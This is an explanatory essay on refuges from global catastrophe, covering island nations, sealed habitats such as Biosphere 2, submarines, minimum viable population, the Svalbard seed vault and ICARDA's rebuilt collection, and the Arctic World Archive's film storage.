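In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson argues that the aftermath of a catastrophe could kill more people than the event itself. A modern society needs electricity, water, transport and medicine at once, and a long failure of one can bring down the rest. People also have less reason to cooperate in a severe crisis. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may take one to stay alive. Once people expect that, they stop investing in anything others could steal.

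Hanson's case for refuges starts from the sizes of past wars. The chance that a war kills more than *s* people is roughly proportional to

*s*^−0.41.

A war with twice the death toll is only about 25% rarer (2^−0.41 ≈ 0.75), so most of the expected deaths come from the very largest wars. Nobody knows whether this pattern holds for wars that kill nearly everyone.

If it does, the risk of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If they hardly differ, a large enough war kills everybody, and by Hanson's figures the chance of that is about 1 in 1,000 a year. Almost no war would leave just a handful of people, so preparing for that case would be pointless. But if some people are much safer than others because they live far away or have stored food, the yearly chance of a war that kills everyone falls below 1 in 3 million. The yearly chance of a war that leaves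 fewer than 100 people, whom Hanson assumes to be too few to recover, is 1 in 500,000. On those figures, even a refuge that worked in every such case would have only a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving humanity in a century.

Hanson calls his analysis crude, and wars of the past say little about a future war with AI. But other writers also find that refuges would matter in few disasters. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, describes building a refuge as a bet that a catastrophe will happen, that the people inside will survive it, and that they can then help civilisation recover when nobody else could. He goes through the disasters that other writers have proposed:

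| Disaster | Examples | Would a refuge decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Too destructive | Runaway AI, alien invasion | No, the people inside would die too |
| Not destructive enough | Earthquakes, hurricanes | No, others could rebuild |
| Very long-lasting damage to the environment | Climate change, a nearby supernova | No, the problem would outlast the refuge |
| Short period of intense destruction | Engineered pandemic, bombs designed to spread lasting radiation | Possibly, but others would probably survive |
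| Global famine | Nuclear winter, asteroid, supervolcano | Possibly, if the refuge can keep its food |
| Social collapse | Extreme pandemic or war | Possibly, by keeping a group organised |

Many people already live in places that would serve as refuges by accident. Beckstead mentions submarine crews, survivalists and more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, who know how to live without modern technology. The residents of a purpose-built refuge would be the only people left after a disease only if it reached all of these groups. Even if other people survived, the residents might be the only ones able to rebuild an industrial society, which Beckstead thinks is perhaps the best case for a refuge against that kind of disaster.

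In a famine or a collapse, a refuge would hold only a tiny share of the world's remaining food and skills, but its residents would be together, organised and out of reach of hungry neighbours. Even so, Beckstead suspects that better biosecurity, or ways to increase food production quickly, would do more good than refuges.

Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, defends refuges as protection against disasters that nobody has thought of. Engineers expect complex systems to fail in unforeseen ways, so they add independent barriers. A medieval fortress had a moat, high walls and sometimes an escape route, and its builders could add these without knowing how an enemy would attack. Beckstead replies that an unforeseen disaster would probably resemble the known ones, most of which are too severe or too mild for a refuge to matter. That guess is reasonable, but it is hard to be confident in any claim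 about disasters nobody has imagined.

Some conflicts involving AI do not belong in Beckstead's first row. He puts runaway AI there because a powerful enemy could easily destroy any survivors. A war between two human factions armed with AI could cause a pandemic or a nuclear winter even if neither side wanted to kill everyone, and a refuge might help in either disaster.

### Islands in a pandemic

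An island refuge doesn't have to be built, because the island already has people, farms and hospitals. In *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, Boyd and Wilson (2020) compared 20 island states, each with more than 250,000 people and no land border. They scored them in nine domains covering location, population, resources and society. According to IFLScience, Australia scored 0.71 out of 1, New Zealand 0.68 and Iceland 0.64, and no other island reached 0.5. Iceland's main weakness was its low food production. A later ranking with 14 factors had the same top three, followed by Japan and Cuba, according to Newswise.

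The researchers also advised New Zealand to rehearse closing its border quickly, in a statement quoted by Global & Disaster Medicine. Within months, on 19 March 2020, the government closed the border to nearly everyone except citizens and residents, and a week later it ordered most people to stay at home. By early June the country had no known cases of COVID-19. Returning residents had to spend two weeks in guarded hotels. The border reopened in stages during 2022, after more than 90% of people aged 12 and over had received two doses of vaccine.

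The best measure of the result is excess mortality, the number of deaths above what earlier years would lead one to expect, because it does not depend on testing or on what doctors write on death certificates. In 2020 and 2021 fewer New Zealanders died than expected, partly because the border closure and lockdown also kept out influenza. Deaths rose once the virus spread in 2022, but the total for 2020 to 2023 was still within about 1% of the expected number. The United States had more than a million excess deaths over the same period. At that rate New Zealand would have had about

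1,000,000 × (5.1 million ÷ 335 million) ≈ 15,000.

Being an island was neither enough to make a place a refuge during the pandemic nor necessary. The pandemic's effects varied a great deal among six wealthy island nations, including Ireland and Japan, perhaps because some governments acted earlier and more forcefully, according to a comparison described by the Public Health Communication Centre. China, which has thousands of miles of land border, and the state of Western Australia also served as refuges during the first two years, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022). *No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reports that more democratic islands tended to control their borders better and have fewer deaths. However, China's early success shows that a government can close a border without being democratic.

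COVID-19 was also a fairly easy test. New Zealand found its first case about two months after China reported the outbreak, which gave the government time to watch what happened elsewhere. A disease designed to spread undetected for months could reach the whole country before anyone thought of closing the border. Cargo ships also kept coming while travellers stayed away. New Zealand got its vaccines from factories overseas, which would be impossible if the rest of the world had collapsed.

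### Islands without sunlight or trade

Soot from burning cities could block sunlight and ruin harvests worldwide, and an island could not keep out the cold by closing its border. Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes*, looked for islands that could still feed themselves. They estimated each island's food production after the crop losses that climate scientists had modelled for a war producing 150 million tonnes of soot. Only five of 38 islands met the threshold of 2,200 kilocalories per person per day: Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu.

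They then ranked eight islands on 13 indicators, which also included energy, manufacturing, political stability, education and military spending. These are the results for six of them:

| Island state | Kilocalories per person per day, normally | With 150 million tonnes of soot | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 12,938 | 9,483 | 2.1 |
| New Zealand | 9,569 | 4,000 | 2.5 |
| Iceland | 11,660 | 3,486 | 2.8 |
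| Indonesia | 4,670 | 1,854 | 4.4 |
| Mauritius | 2,352 | 1,948 | 4.7 |
| Philippines | 2,454 | 979 | 5.8 |

Australia could feed about 85 million people besides its own 26 million, and New Zealand another 4 million. Together, the five islands that passed could feed roughly 120 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population. The soot figure is close to a worst case, and Boyd and Wilson mention an estimate of about 30 million tonnes for a war between the United States and Russia. They revised some of their numbers before the paper appeared in a journal but kept the conclusions. The average rank is a rough measure because it gives the share of people who use the internet as much weight as food.

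Enough food does not guarantee that it reaches anybody. Even in the worst case, New Zealand's normally exported dairy products could supply 142% of its people's calories, but farmers need diesel to run tractors and collect milk. The country closed its only oil refinery in 2022 and now imports all of its petrol and diesel. Since January 2025 the law has required fuel companies to hold about 21 days' worth of diesel. If the government cut diesel use to a fifth of normal, that would last

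21 × 5 = 105 days.

New Zealand also imports most of its medicines and many parts for its power stations and telephone networks. Hospitals could run out of insulin or antibiotics long before anyone went hungry. Boyd and Wilson fear that as parts failed, the country could return to something like eighteenth-century farming. They admit that earlier work, including their own pandemic ranking, may have paid too little attention to trade. According to *New Zealand island nations could produce enough food in nuclear winter* (2023), the researchers knew of no government plan for such a catastrophe and no decision about who would get rationed goods first.

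Jehn and colleagues reviewed 152 documents on disasters including nuclear war, pandemics and the loss of electricity. They found no country that could withstand all of these disasters. Australia did best across the widest range, but would still need trade. The review supports the earlier rankings less than it may seem to, because it partly counted how often other researchers had named each country, and Matt Boyd is a co-author.

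### Two years in Biosphere 2

If a disease reached every island, people might need a place sealed from the outside air. The most ambitious trial of such a place began on 26 September 1991, when four men and four women entered Biosphere 2, a sealed glass and steel complex in the Arizona desert. It covered 1.27 hectares and contained a farm, a small rainforest and an artificial ocean. The crew planned to live for two years on what grew inside, and they stayed until 26 September 1993.

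But they needed outside help. Over the first 16 months, oxygen fell from 20.9% of the air to about 14.5%, which made breathing feel as it would at an altitude of about 4,000 metres. The crew became exhausted, and in January 1993 the managers began pumping in oxygen.

The cause took some detective work. Microbes in the farm's rich soil were using up oxygen and giving off carbon dioxide. Plants would normally have turned that carbon dioxide back into oxygen, but the bare concrete inside the building was absorbing much of it first:

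Ca(OH)₂ + CO₂ → CaCO₃ + H₂O.

Each molecule of carbon dioxide that the concrete walls absorbed took two atoms of oxygen with it. The geochemist Jeff Severinghaus and his colleagues worked this out partly by comparing carbon isotopes in the concrete and the air, and published the result in 1994.

The farm supplied about four fifths of the crew's food, and stores from earlier harvests supplied most of the rest. Crew members were hungry for much of the first year and lost about 16% of their body weight on average. They split into two groups of four that barely spoke to each other. Jebari thinks hunger and low oxygen probably hurt morale, so a better-supplied refuge might avoid some of the conflict. A second crew entered in March 1994 but left after six months, following a dispute over the project's management.

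Builders could avoid the concrete problem by sealing the walls. It is more worrying that a well-funded project missed it, and that the crew survived a slow failure because people outside could send oxygen, which nobody could do after a real catastrophe. Jebari wants crews to live in a refuge all the time, partly so that they would discover such problems while help was still available.

His refuge would also be much bigger. He proposes about 150 residents, roughly the number of people with whom one person can keep up stable relationships, and enough food production for decades. Biosphere 2 used about 250 square metres of farmland per person, so 150 people would need

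150 × 250 = 37,500 square metres,

or about five football pitches. Underground, lamps would have to replace the sun. At 100 watts per square metre, a fairly modest assumption, the lighting alone would use 3.75 megawatts. Jebari suggests a small nuclear reactor such as Toshiba's 4S, designed to produce 10 megawatts for 30 years without refuelling. That would be enough, but Toshiba has never built one.

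Nearly all of that electricity would turn into heat, which the refuge would have to remove. Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015), in *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, suggest running pipes into the surrounding rock, using groundwater, or building inside a glacier. They also suggest making food chemically, which would take less energy than growing it, although people might not enjoy eating it. Their ideal refuge would not depend on the Earth's surface at all. Biosphere 2 fell well short of that, since it used sunlight for its crops and outside generators for its pumps and cooling.

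### Submarines, clean rooms and other planets

Navies already operate something close to an independent refuge, the nuclear submarine. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (2017) argues that nuclear submarines, or vessels derived from them, would be a cheap way to save a small group. A submarine's reactor can run for years and supply oxygen and fresh water. Food is the main limit. According to Beckstead, American crews of more than 100 can stay underwater for over 90 days, but they eventually need to reach a harbour with stored food. Most submariners are also men, so a typical crew would be poorly suited to repopulation.

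Jebari estimates the cost of an underground refuge from that of an American missile submarine, which carries a crew of 155 and costs $2 billion. He allows that the refuge could cost ten times as much. At $20 billion, each of its 150 places would cost about $133 million, compared with 1,400 francs for a place in a Swiss shelter.

Some recent proposals for pandemic shelters are much cheaper and would protect people at home. In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who funds biosecurity work at the foundation Coefficient Giving, argued for stockpiling reusable respirators and using simple filters to turn ordinary rooms into clean ones. As in a Swiss shelter, a fan keeps unfiltered air out. A HEPA filter stops at least 99.97% of the tiny particles used to test it, so somebody who never left the room would breathe in at most about 0.03% of the outdoor dose.

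Someone who went outside unprotected for fifteen minutes a day, about 1% of the time, would get more than 30 times as much exposure in those minutes as during the rest of the day. A respirator that cut exposure fiftyfold would reduce the extra dose to about 0.02% of what they would get from a full day outside unprotected. Clean rooms therefore need respirators too, and they still depend on food deliveries and electricity. Meeting these needs might be manageable for a few months, but it would be much harder with something like mirror bacteria, which might survive in soil for years.

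A settlement on the Moon or Mars would be further from most disasters than any bunker. Jebari started from an estimate of 35 billion dollars for a four-person lunar base, with running costs of about 7 billion a year. Multiplying by 20 gives 700 billion for 80 people, plus about 150 billion a year. Launches have become cheaper since 2014, but his figure left out the industry that the settlers would need to survive once supply ships stopped coming. Nobody knows whether children could grow up healthy in such low gravity. Baum and colleagues would reduce the cost by adding refuges to missions that governments or companies wanted anyway, but the refuges would then depend on those missions going ahead.

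### How many people are enough?

The minimum viable population is the smallest group that has a given chance of surviving for a given time. Published estimates for humans range from about 100 to more than 40,000. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi calculated in 2018 that 98 people could start a 6,300-year voyage to another star. Cameron Smith estimated in 2014 that an interstellar voyage would need 14,000 to 44,000 people. In 2007, Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median minimum viable population of about 4,200 across 212 species of animals and plants.

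These researchers were answering different questions. Marin and Beluffi assumed that the travellers would follow strict rules about who could have children with whom. Smith wanted a group that would keep most of its genetic diversity even if a disaster killed many of its members. Jean-Marc Salotti's 2020 estimate of 110 people for a settlement on Mars is based mainly on the hours of work needed to keep everyone alive.

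Genetic estimates depend heavily on time. If *N* people in each generation contribute equally to the next, the share of the original genetic diversity that remains after *t* generations is about

(1 − 1/2*N*)ᵗ.

| *N* | After 10 generations (about 250 years) | After 100 generations (about 2,500 years) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 37% |
| 150 | 97% | 72% |
| 500 | 99% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% | 99% |

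A group of 150 would therefore do well if it grew quickly, but would have some trouble if it stayed small for thousands of years. *N* is also smaller than the total number of people, because some are too old to have children and others don't have any.

Hanson's threshold of 100 rests partly on evidence that about 70 people each founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. The American figure is an estimate of effective population size, so the real group was probably larger. Those settlers arrived in healthy places full of food, and geneticists can study them only because they succeeded. The Norse in Greenland numbered around 2,000 and still died out or left after more than four centuries. Hanson adds that humanity might need many thousands of survivors if they were scattered and could not reach each other.

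Bad luck can wipe out a small group long before inbreeding does. The biologist Russell Lande argued in *Genetics and Demography in Biological Conservation* that births and deaths usually matter sooner than genetics for wild populations. The chance that no more than a fifth of the babies in a generation are girls is about 5% if there are ten babies, and about 1 in 80,000 if there are fifty.

Frozen eggs, sperm or embryos could help with genetic diversity. Hanson speculates that if the technology were reliable enough, humanity might be able to restart from one fertile woman, though she would presumably need other help too. By his formula for wars, halving the number of survivors needed would make extinction about 25% less likely.

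The population would recover sooner than industry. At 2% growth a year, 150 people could have 8 billion descendants in about 900 years. But Hanson thinks 100 survivors could not keep modern machines running and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He estimates they would need up to 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity, so he suggests filling a refuge with people who already hunt or farm for a living. Jebari would include solar panels, machine tools and technical manuals, hoping that survivors could skip most of that time.

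### Surviving a war, and surviving a search

Distant islands have the best record against the side effects of a conflict elsewhere. If two distant powers released a disease or filled the sky with soot, New Zealand and Australia could keep millions of people alive with preparations that would also help in ordinary emergencies. A sealed habitat would add protection against a disease that reached the islands, but it would hold far fewer people, and there is much less evidence that it would work.

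Refuges offer much less protection against deliberate pursuit. Islands cannot hide, and New Zealand spends only about 3 billion dollars a year on defence. Jebari and Baum and colleagues both want secret refuges, which is hard to combine with regular changes of crew. If 150 people moved in and out each year, then after 30 years about

30 × 150 = 4,500

former residents would know about the place, besides the builders and everyone's families. A refuge that gave off several megawatts of heat might also be visible to sensors. The drones that hunt down survivors in AI 2027 would have plenty of clues. Submarines are much harder to find, but only until they run out of food.

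Beckstead points out that remote peoples would not be safe either, since someone trying to kill every human could spray a disease over them from aircraft.

A refuge that an enemy could find and destroy also loses much of its bargaining value. A refuge can help people negotiate better terms by removing the risk of extinction, but an enemy who knows where it is can threaten it too. A government could announce that a refuge exists and keep its location secret, though it would then have to convince the enemy that the refuge was real.

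### Who gets in

Jebari would choose residents roughly as American courts choose jurors. The state would draft people aged 18 to 40 at random, pay them a little for their lost income, and send them underground for about a year with a small staff of doctors, engineers and other specialists. Some people could refuse on medical grounds, and the organisers would exclude anyone likely to cope badly or endanger the group. A hundred such refuges would hold 15,000 people, or about one in 550,000 of the world's people.

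A lottery is fairer than selling places, but it would select few subsistence farmers. Private companies already sell places. Beckstead reports that one firm had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC.

Once the doors closed, residents might have to leave friends and relatives outside. Jebari suggests that the doors could lock automatically for a while after a signal of disaster, such as a sudden fall in share prices, or that opening them could require a majority vote. Automatic locking would produce false alarms. For example, American shares lost about a fifth of their value on one day in October 1987, when there was no disaster that required a refuge.

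Island governments face the same choice on a larger scale. New Zealand might be able to feed 4 million foreigners, but it might not let them in. During the pandemic, even its own citizens abroad had to compete for places in the quarantine hotels, for a time through a lottery. In 2022 the High Court ruled that the system had unjustifiably limited some citizens' right to come home.

A refuge could also make its owners more reckless. Suppose a leader would personally gain 1 if a risky policy worked and lose 100 if it caused a catastrophe. The policy would be worth the risk to him only if the chance of catastrophe was below about 1%. If a refuge cut his own loss to 20, he could accept a chance of nearly 5%, though a catastrophe would be as bad as before for everyone else.

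The heads of AI companies could face the same problem. In 2016 *The New Yorker* reported that if a pandemic came, Sam Altman of OpenAI planned to fly to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel, who had a house there. Thiel is a New Zealand citizen but Altman is not, so Altman probably could not have entered the country by late March 2020. A bunker would also give little confidence to someone who expects an uncontrolled AI to find every bunker.

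There is little evidence about how leaders with refuges behave. American and Soviet leaders had bunkers for most of the Cold War and never started a nuclear war, but missiles might have arrived before they could get inside, and most of them presumably cared about people who had no bunker. Jebari's lottery would avoid giving leaders a special reason to take risks, since a president would almost certainly be outside with everyone else. But it would only work if governments gave up their existing bunkers.

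## The Svalbard seed vault

Anyone who survived a catastrophe in a refuge would eventually need seed to farm again. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault stores backup copies of seed collections from around the world. Norway opened it in 2008 inside a mountain on the Arctic island of Spitsbergen. Scientists have already used it to rebuild a collection they lost in the Syrian war.

The originals are in gene banks, which keep seeds, plant tissue or living plants for researchers and breeders. A breeder might search a gene bank's wheat for resistance to a new fungus. *Genebanks at Risk* puts the total at nearly 7.4 million samples in about 1,750 gene banks and collections, though many of the samples are duplicates.

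### How the vault works

A gene bank dries its seeds, seals them in airtight packets and sends them to Svalbard in boxes. A typical packet holds a few hundred seeds. The vault's cooling system keeps the seeds at −18°C. If the system broke down, the frozen ground around the chambers would still keep the seeds a few degrees below zero.

Any gene bank that gives researchers and breeders access to its seeds can store copies in the vault, as Asdal and Guarino explain in *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault* (2018). Storage is free. The seeds still belong to the gene bank that sent them, and nobody else can withdraw them, according to Seed World's *Global Seed Vault Marks Year-End with 21,000 New Samples* (2025).

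The vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 others arrived in October. The vault has room for 4.5 million, according to News Ghana's *Arctic Seed Vault Hits 1.3 Million Samples in Historic 2026 Deposit* (2026), so it is a little under a third full.

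Even frozen seeds eventually die. NordGen, the Nordic countries' gene bank, manages the deposits, and NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* warns that some samples are getting old and that gene banks will have to replace them. Nobody knows exactly how long each crop will last. NordGen and its partners have therefore put test seeds of 14 crops in the vault and will check some of them every ten years for a century, starting in 2030. If samples last 50 years on average, gene banks will have to regrow

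1,400,000 ÷ 50 = 28,000

of them a year just to keep the present collection alive.

### How ICARDA rebuilt its collection

The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, or ICARDA, kept its gene bank at Tel Hadya, south of Aleppo. The collection of about 141,000 samples included wheat, barley, lentils, chickpeas and their wild relatives. ICARDA began sending copies to Svalbard in 2008, three years before the Syrian war started. Its staff shipped another 14,363 samples between 2012 and 2014, according to ISAAA's *International Rescue Brings Syria's Seed Collection Back to Svalbard*. By then the vault had copies of about 83% of the collection, and a further 13,939 samples had gone to Turkey.

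Armed opposition groups took over the site in 2012, and ICARDA evacuated it in 2015, Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025) reports. The seeds there were still safe in 2015, by ICARDA's account, but its staff could no longer regrow them or send them to breeders. They decided to start again in Lebanon and Morocco with the copies from Svalbard, which they withdrew in three shipments:

| Year | Samples sent to Lebanon | Samples sent to Morocco |
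|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 |
| Total | 36,287 | 80,189 |

These figures come from ICARDA and add up to all 116,476 samples it had deposited. Morocco received most of the wheat and barley, and Lebanon received most of the wild relatives and fodder plants.

The scientists withdrew the first seeds in September 2015, sowed them in November and harvested new seed in 2016. By September 2017 they had returned more than 20,000 fresh samples to the vault, according to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. The work was nerve-racking because each packet held few seeds. The gene bank's manager, Mariana Yazbek, told Mother Jones in *These Rare Seeds Escaped Syria’s War* (2020) that she worried about drought, pests and a fire that could destroy a whole season's crop. Withdrawing the seeds in stages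 limited how much one bad season could destroy.

By 2020 ICARDA had regrown more than 100,000 samples and sent 81,000 back to Svalbard. NordGen counted 124,658 ICARDA samples there at the end of 2025, more than ICARDA had deposited before the withdrawals, though some may be new material rather than replacements. ICARDA therefore needed about a year to produce its first new seed, five years to regrow most of the collection, and up to ten to have a full set of copies in the vault again.

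ICARDA did need its backup copies. In March 2026 ICARDA's Zakaria Kehel told the Syrian state news agency SANA that the entire original collection at Tel Hadya was gone, but that fewer than 2,000 samples were permanently lost. The copies in Svalbard and Turkey alone would have left about 10,600 missing, so if his figure covers the whole collection, ICARDA must have recovered most of those from other gene banks.

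### Ukraine and Sudan

Ukraine had copied far less of its collection before it was at war. Its national gene bank in Kharkiv has more than 154,300 samples, and in 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion, only 2,782 of them had copies in Svalbard. That May the fighting damaged a research site near the gene bank, though the main collection survived. Ukraine sent another 773 samples in October 2026, including buckwheat, barley and peas. That makes

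(2,782 + 773) ÷ 154,300 ≈ 2.3%

of the collection. Officials put the share transferred so far at about 10%, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Ukraine transfers samples from national seed collection to Global Seed Vault*, but this doesn't fit the vault's records unless it includes copies in other places. Ukraine has also moved 51,000 samples to the west of the country and opened a permanent backup centre. These samples are further from the front, but Russian missiles can still reach them.

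Sudan's civil war nearly destroyed the country's collection of sorghum and pearl millet, according to Food Ingredients First's *Arctic “doomsday vault” in Norway gets 14,000 new seed samples*. In 2024 the gene bank's staff rescued 1,884 samples. NordGen dried and repacked them in Sweden, and they reached the vault in February 2025. Sudan already had about 2,800 samples there.

Gene banks leave seeds uncopied mostly because copying takes money and labour. They often have to grow another crop to fill a second packet. NordGen notes that many poorer gene banks send seeds to Svalbard only when an outside project pays for it. An emergency reserve now exists for gene banks at risk, and the vault's managers donated a €50,000 prize to it, according to FAO's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault partners donate EUR 50 000*. Such sums are small next to the cost of rebuilding a collection, but for a gene bank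 near a front line, even enough money to pack and ship a few thousand samples could make a big difference.

### One mountain in one country

In October 2016, after unusually warm and wet weather, water ran into the vault's entrance tunnel and froze there. It never reached the seeds. The designers had expected the ground around the tunnel to refreeze after construction, but it had not. Norway replaced the tunnel with a watertight concrete one, improved the drainage and moved heat-producing equipment into a separate building. In 2018 the government set aside 100 million kroner for the work, more than twice the 45 million the vault had cost to build.

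The vault also depends heavily on Norway, which owns it and pays for much of its operation. The agreement under which the Norwegian government, NordGen and an international fund called the Crop Trust run the vault began in July 2017 and lasts ten years, so they will soon have to renew it. A 1920 treaty bans the use of Svalbard for war, but that would not stop a missile. (A data archive in a nearby mine has the same problem.)

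Bombing the vault would not by itself wipe out any crop variety, since the originals are in other countries. The danger is a war that destroys both the vault and the originals. The varieties in Ukraine's small deposit are safer than the rest of its collection, because an attacker would have to hit both Kharkiv and Spitsbergen to destroy them. But a worldwide war could easily reach both places, and the vault's location is public, so an AI trying to ruin farming could find it.

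Some important plants are not suited to the vault. Cocoa and coconut seeds die if they dry out, and most bananas that people eat have no seeds. Gene banks have to keep these as living plants or tissue, which needs constant care or very low temperatures. Many wild relatives of crops are also missing from gene banks, although breeders value them for traits such as drought resistance. According to *Review of Crop Wild Relative Conservation and Use*, a study of 1,076 kinds of these plants found that gene banks had too few samples of 95% of them and no seed for a third.

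### From a packet of seed to a meal

The vault contains very little food. Five hundred wheat seeds weigh about 20 grams. If every sample weighed that much, all 1.4 million would weigh

1,400,000 × 20 grams = 28 tonnes.

By comparison, a seed store near Aleppo that a Saudi aid agency recently repaired can hold 8,000 tonnes, according to Arab News' *KSrelief implements agricultural project in Eastern Aleppo*.

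A packet can still grow into a large harvest if farmers keep replanting the whole crop. Suppose they start with 20 grams of wheat and sow 120 kilograms per hectare once they have enough. At that rate, a harvest of 30 times the seed would be 3.6 tonnes per hectare, close to today's world average. Without fertiliser or working pumps, they might get only ten times the seed.

| Harvests | Wheat at 30 times the seed | Wheat at 10 times the seed |
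|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 kg | 0.2 kg |
| 3 | 540 kg | 20 kg |
| 5 | 486 tonnes | 2 tonnes |
| 7 | 437,000 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

Somebody living almost entirely on wheat needs roughly 240 kilograms a year. After five harvests, the packet could feed about 2,000 people or only eight, depending on the yield, and only if they kept no seed for the next year. Careful gardeners could do better in the first small plots. But anyone growing the wheat would need land, the skill to farm it, and something else to eat for years.

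Syria's experience suggests that the faster column is optimistic. Agricultural researchers there are raising their output of pure starter seed from 10 to 50 kilograms for each approved variety of wheat or barley. But farmers will receive the resulting seed only after five years, according to SANA, partly because it has to stay pure and free of disease.

Old varieties take even longer to become useful. Most seeds in a gene bank go to researchers and breeders, who cross them with modern crops. In November 2026 SANA reported that Syria had recovered 231 wheat samples from Britain, part of a collection that a Cambridge scientist assembled about a century ago. Syrian researchers expect to spend one or two years evaluating the samples, about seven breeding new varieties and another seven testing them, so a farmer might wait 15 years for a better wheat.

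The aid project near Aleppo also suggests what farmers need besides seed. Its workers repaired irrigation canals and pumping stations, installed solar-powered pumps, supplied a seed-cleaning machine and trained farmers. The work took a year and directly helped 2,750 families, in a country where agencies and suppliers were still working.

### Compared with restoring a file

Restoring an AI model from its file takes hours if the hardware is ready, whereas ICARDA took about five years to regrow most of its seed collection. ICARDA also had to empty its part of the vault to plant the seeds, but the owner of a file can copy it and leave the backup in place.

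Checking that a seed collection is complete and alive is also harder than checking a digital backup. In 2023 NordGen found that 12 of its own registered samples were not in their boxes. Two years later a box from another gene bank broke in transit, and four samples went missing. A computer can compare a copied file with the original in minutes, but testing whether seeds are alive usually means germinating some of them. A regrown sample is also not an exact copy, because some plants die before producing seed and others pick up pollen from their neighbours.

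Still, the restoration of ICARDA's collection is strong evidence that a distant store of copies can survive a war and replace a lost gene bank. It is much weaker evidence that this would work in a war that killed the farmers too. ICARDA's scientists survived, Lebanon and Morocco gave them places to work, and the Crop Trust paid for the shipments. Farmers who fled Syria also saved some local vegetable varieties by taking seeds with them. One of them, Ibrahim al-Youssef, told Syria Direct that he had learned to reproduce seeds while working with other growers on a farm in Lebanon. He returned home in December 2024 with a practical skill that a store of frozen seeds could not have preserved.

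If an attack killed most of the world's farmers, the survivors could probably find more seed in ordinary barns than in the whole vault, and they might have no way of reaching Spitsbergen. The vault's crop varieties would matter more to later generations, if they had breeders again and faced a new crop disease or a changed climate. The vault does little to weaken a threat of famine, because people would starve long before they could eat anything grown from its seed.

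The islands most likely to keep farming through a global disaster need the vault less, since some of them have large seed collections of their own. Australia's gene banks have sent more than 65,000 copies of their seed samples to Svalbard, but the originals are in Australia, which Boyd and Wilson ranked first for surviving a nuclear winter.

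## Archives of human knowledge

Ibrahim al-Youssef learned to reproduce seeds because other growers could show him how. After a much larger disaster, survivors might have to learn from written records instead, and several organisations are trying to make enough of those records last.

The Arctic World Archive is about 300 metres inside a disused coal mine near the seed vault on Spitsbergen. The Norwegian company Piql, which makes film for storing data, started it in 2017, and it became an independent foundation in 2025. Customers pay to store whatever they like. BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* mentions manuscripts from the Vatican Library, satellite observations of the Earth and Edvard Munch's *The Scream*. Guinness has stored the history of its beer there. Antena3.ro's *35 de țări și-au trimis memoria în Arctica. România lipsește* (2026) reports that the archive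 has taken in more than 130 deposits from 35 countries, and that nobody decides what is worth saving. A collection that grows this way could easily lack something that survivors badly need.

### The Arctic Code Vault

The best-documented deposit comes from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. On 2 February 2020 GitHub copied every public project that people had recently worked on, along with older ones that many users had bookmarked. GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault* puts the total at 21 terabytes on 186 reels of film. GitHub took only the latest version of each project and usually left out large binaries (files, such as finished programs, that people cannot read directly), so anyone who wanted to use the code would often have to build a working program from it first.

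Piql stores data as patterns of tiny squares, rather like QR codes. Each square is one of four shades of grey, so it can represent two bits. A frame has 8 million squares, by the figures in Piql's *Behind Our Services*, and a reel has about 65,000 frames. That makes

8,000,000 × 2 bits × 65,000 ≈ 1.04 trillion bits, or 130 gigabytes.

Piql gives the usable capacity as 120 gigabytes. Some of the rest presumably goes on correcting errors.

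Estimates of how long the film will last vary a lot. GitHub's *Our Approach* gives 500 years by an international standard and twice that in simulated ageing. A research firm, Norner, found 750 years at 21°C, according to ITPro's *Deep-freeze data that will last 1,000 years*, and the archive now advertises 2,000. Nobody has waited to find out. In tests of this kind, technicians speed up the film's decay and work out how long it would take under normal conditions. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions run half as fast for every 10 degrees of cooling. If the mine stays at about −4°C, which is 25 degrees colder than in Norner's estimate, the film would last

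750 × 2^2.5 ≈ 4,200 years.

The advertised figure is therefore chemically plausible, but the calculation leaves out floods, looters and bombs. Water got into the seed vault's tunnel eight years after the vault opened.

GitHub worries more about whether anyone will remember the reels. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* explains that the company put them in a decorated 1.4-tonne steel vault in 2022 so that people who didn't know what it was would at least see that someone had thought it important.

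### Reading the film

Somebody who found a reel would start by reading the first frames with a magnifying glass. They contain a guide in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi and Spanish that explains how to photograph the other frames, convert the shades of grey into bits, decompress the result and separate it into files. The film also has readable source code for the decoding software and instructions for building a reader, so the finder could use any good enough camera or scanner, and a computer to process the images, instead of one of Piql's own machines.

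Without a computer, decoding would be possible in theory but "very tedious and difficult", according to the guide, which PC Gamer's *GitHub has a copy of every open source project in its database* quotes. That is putting it mildly. Someone who noted down one square per second for eight hours a day would need

8,000,000 ÷ 28,800 ≈ 278 days

to copy a single frame, and about 50,000 years for a reel. They would then have to decompress it.

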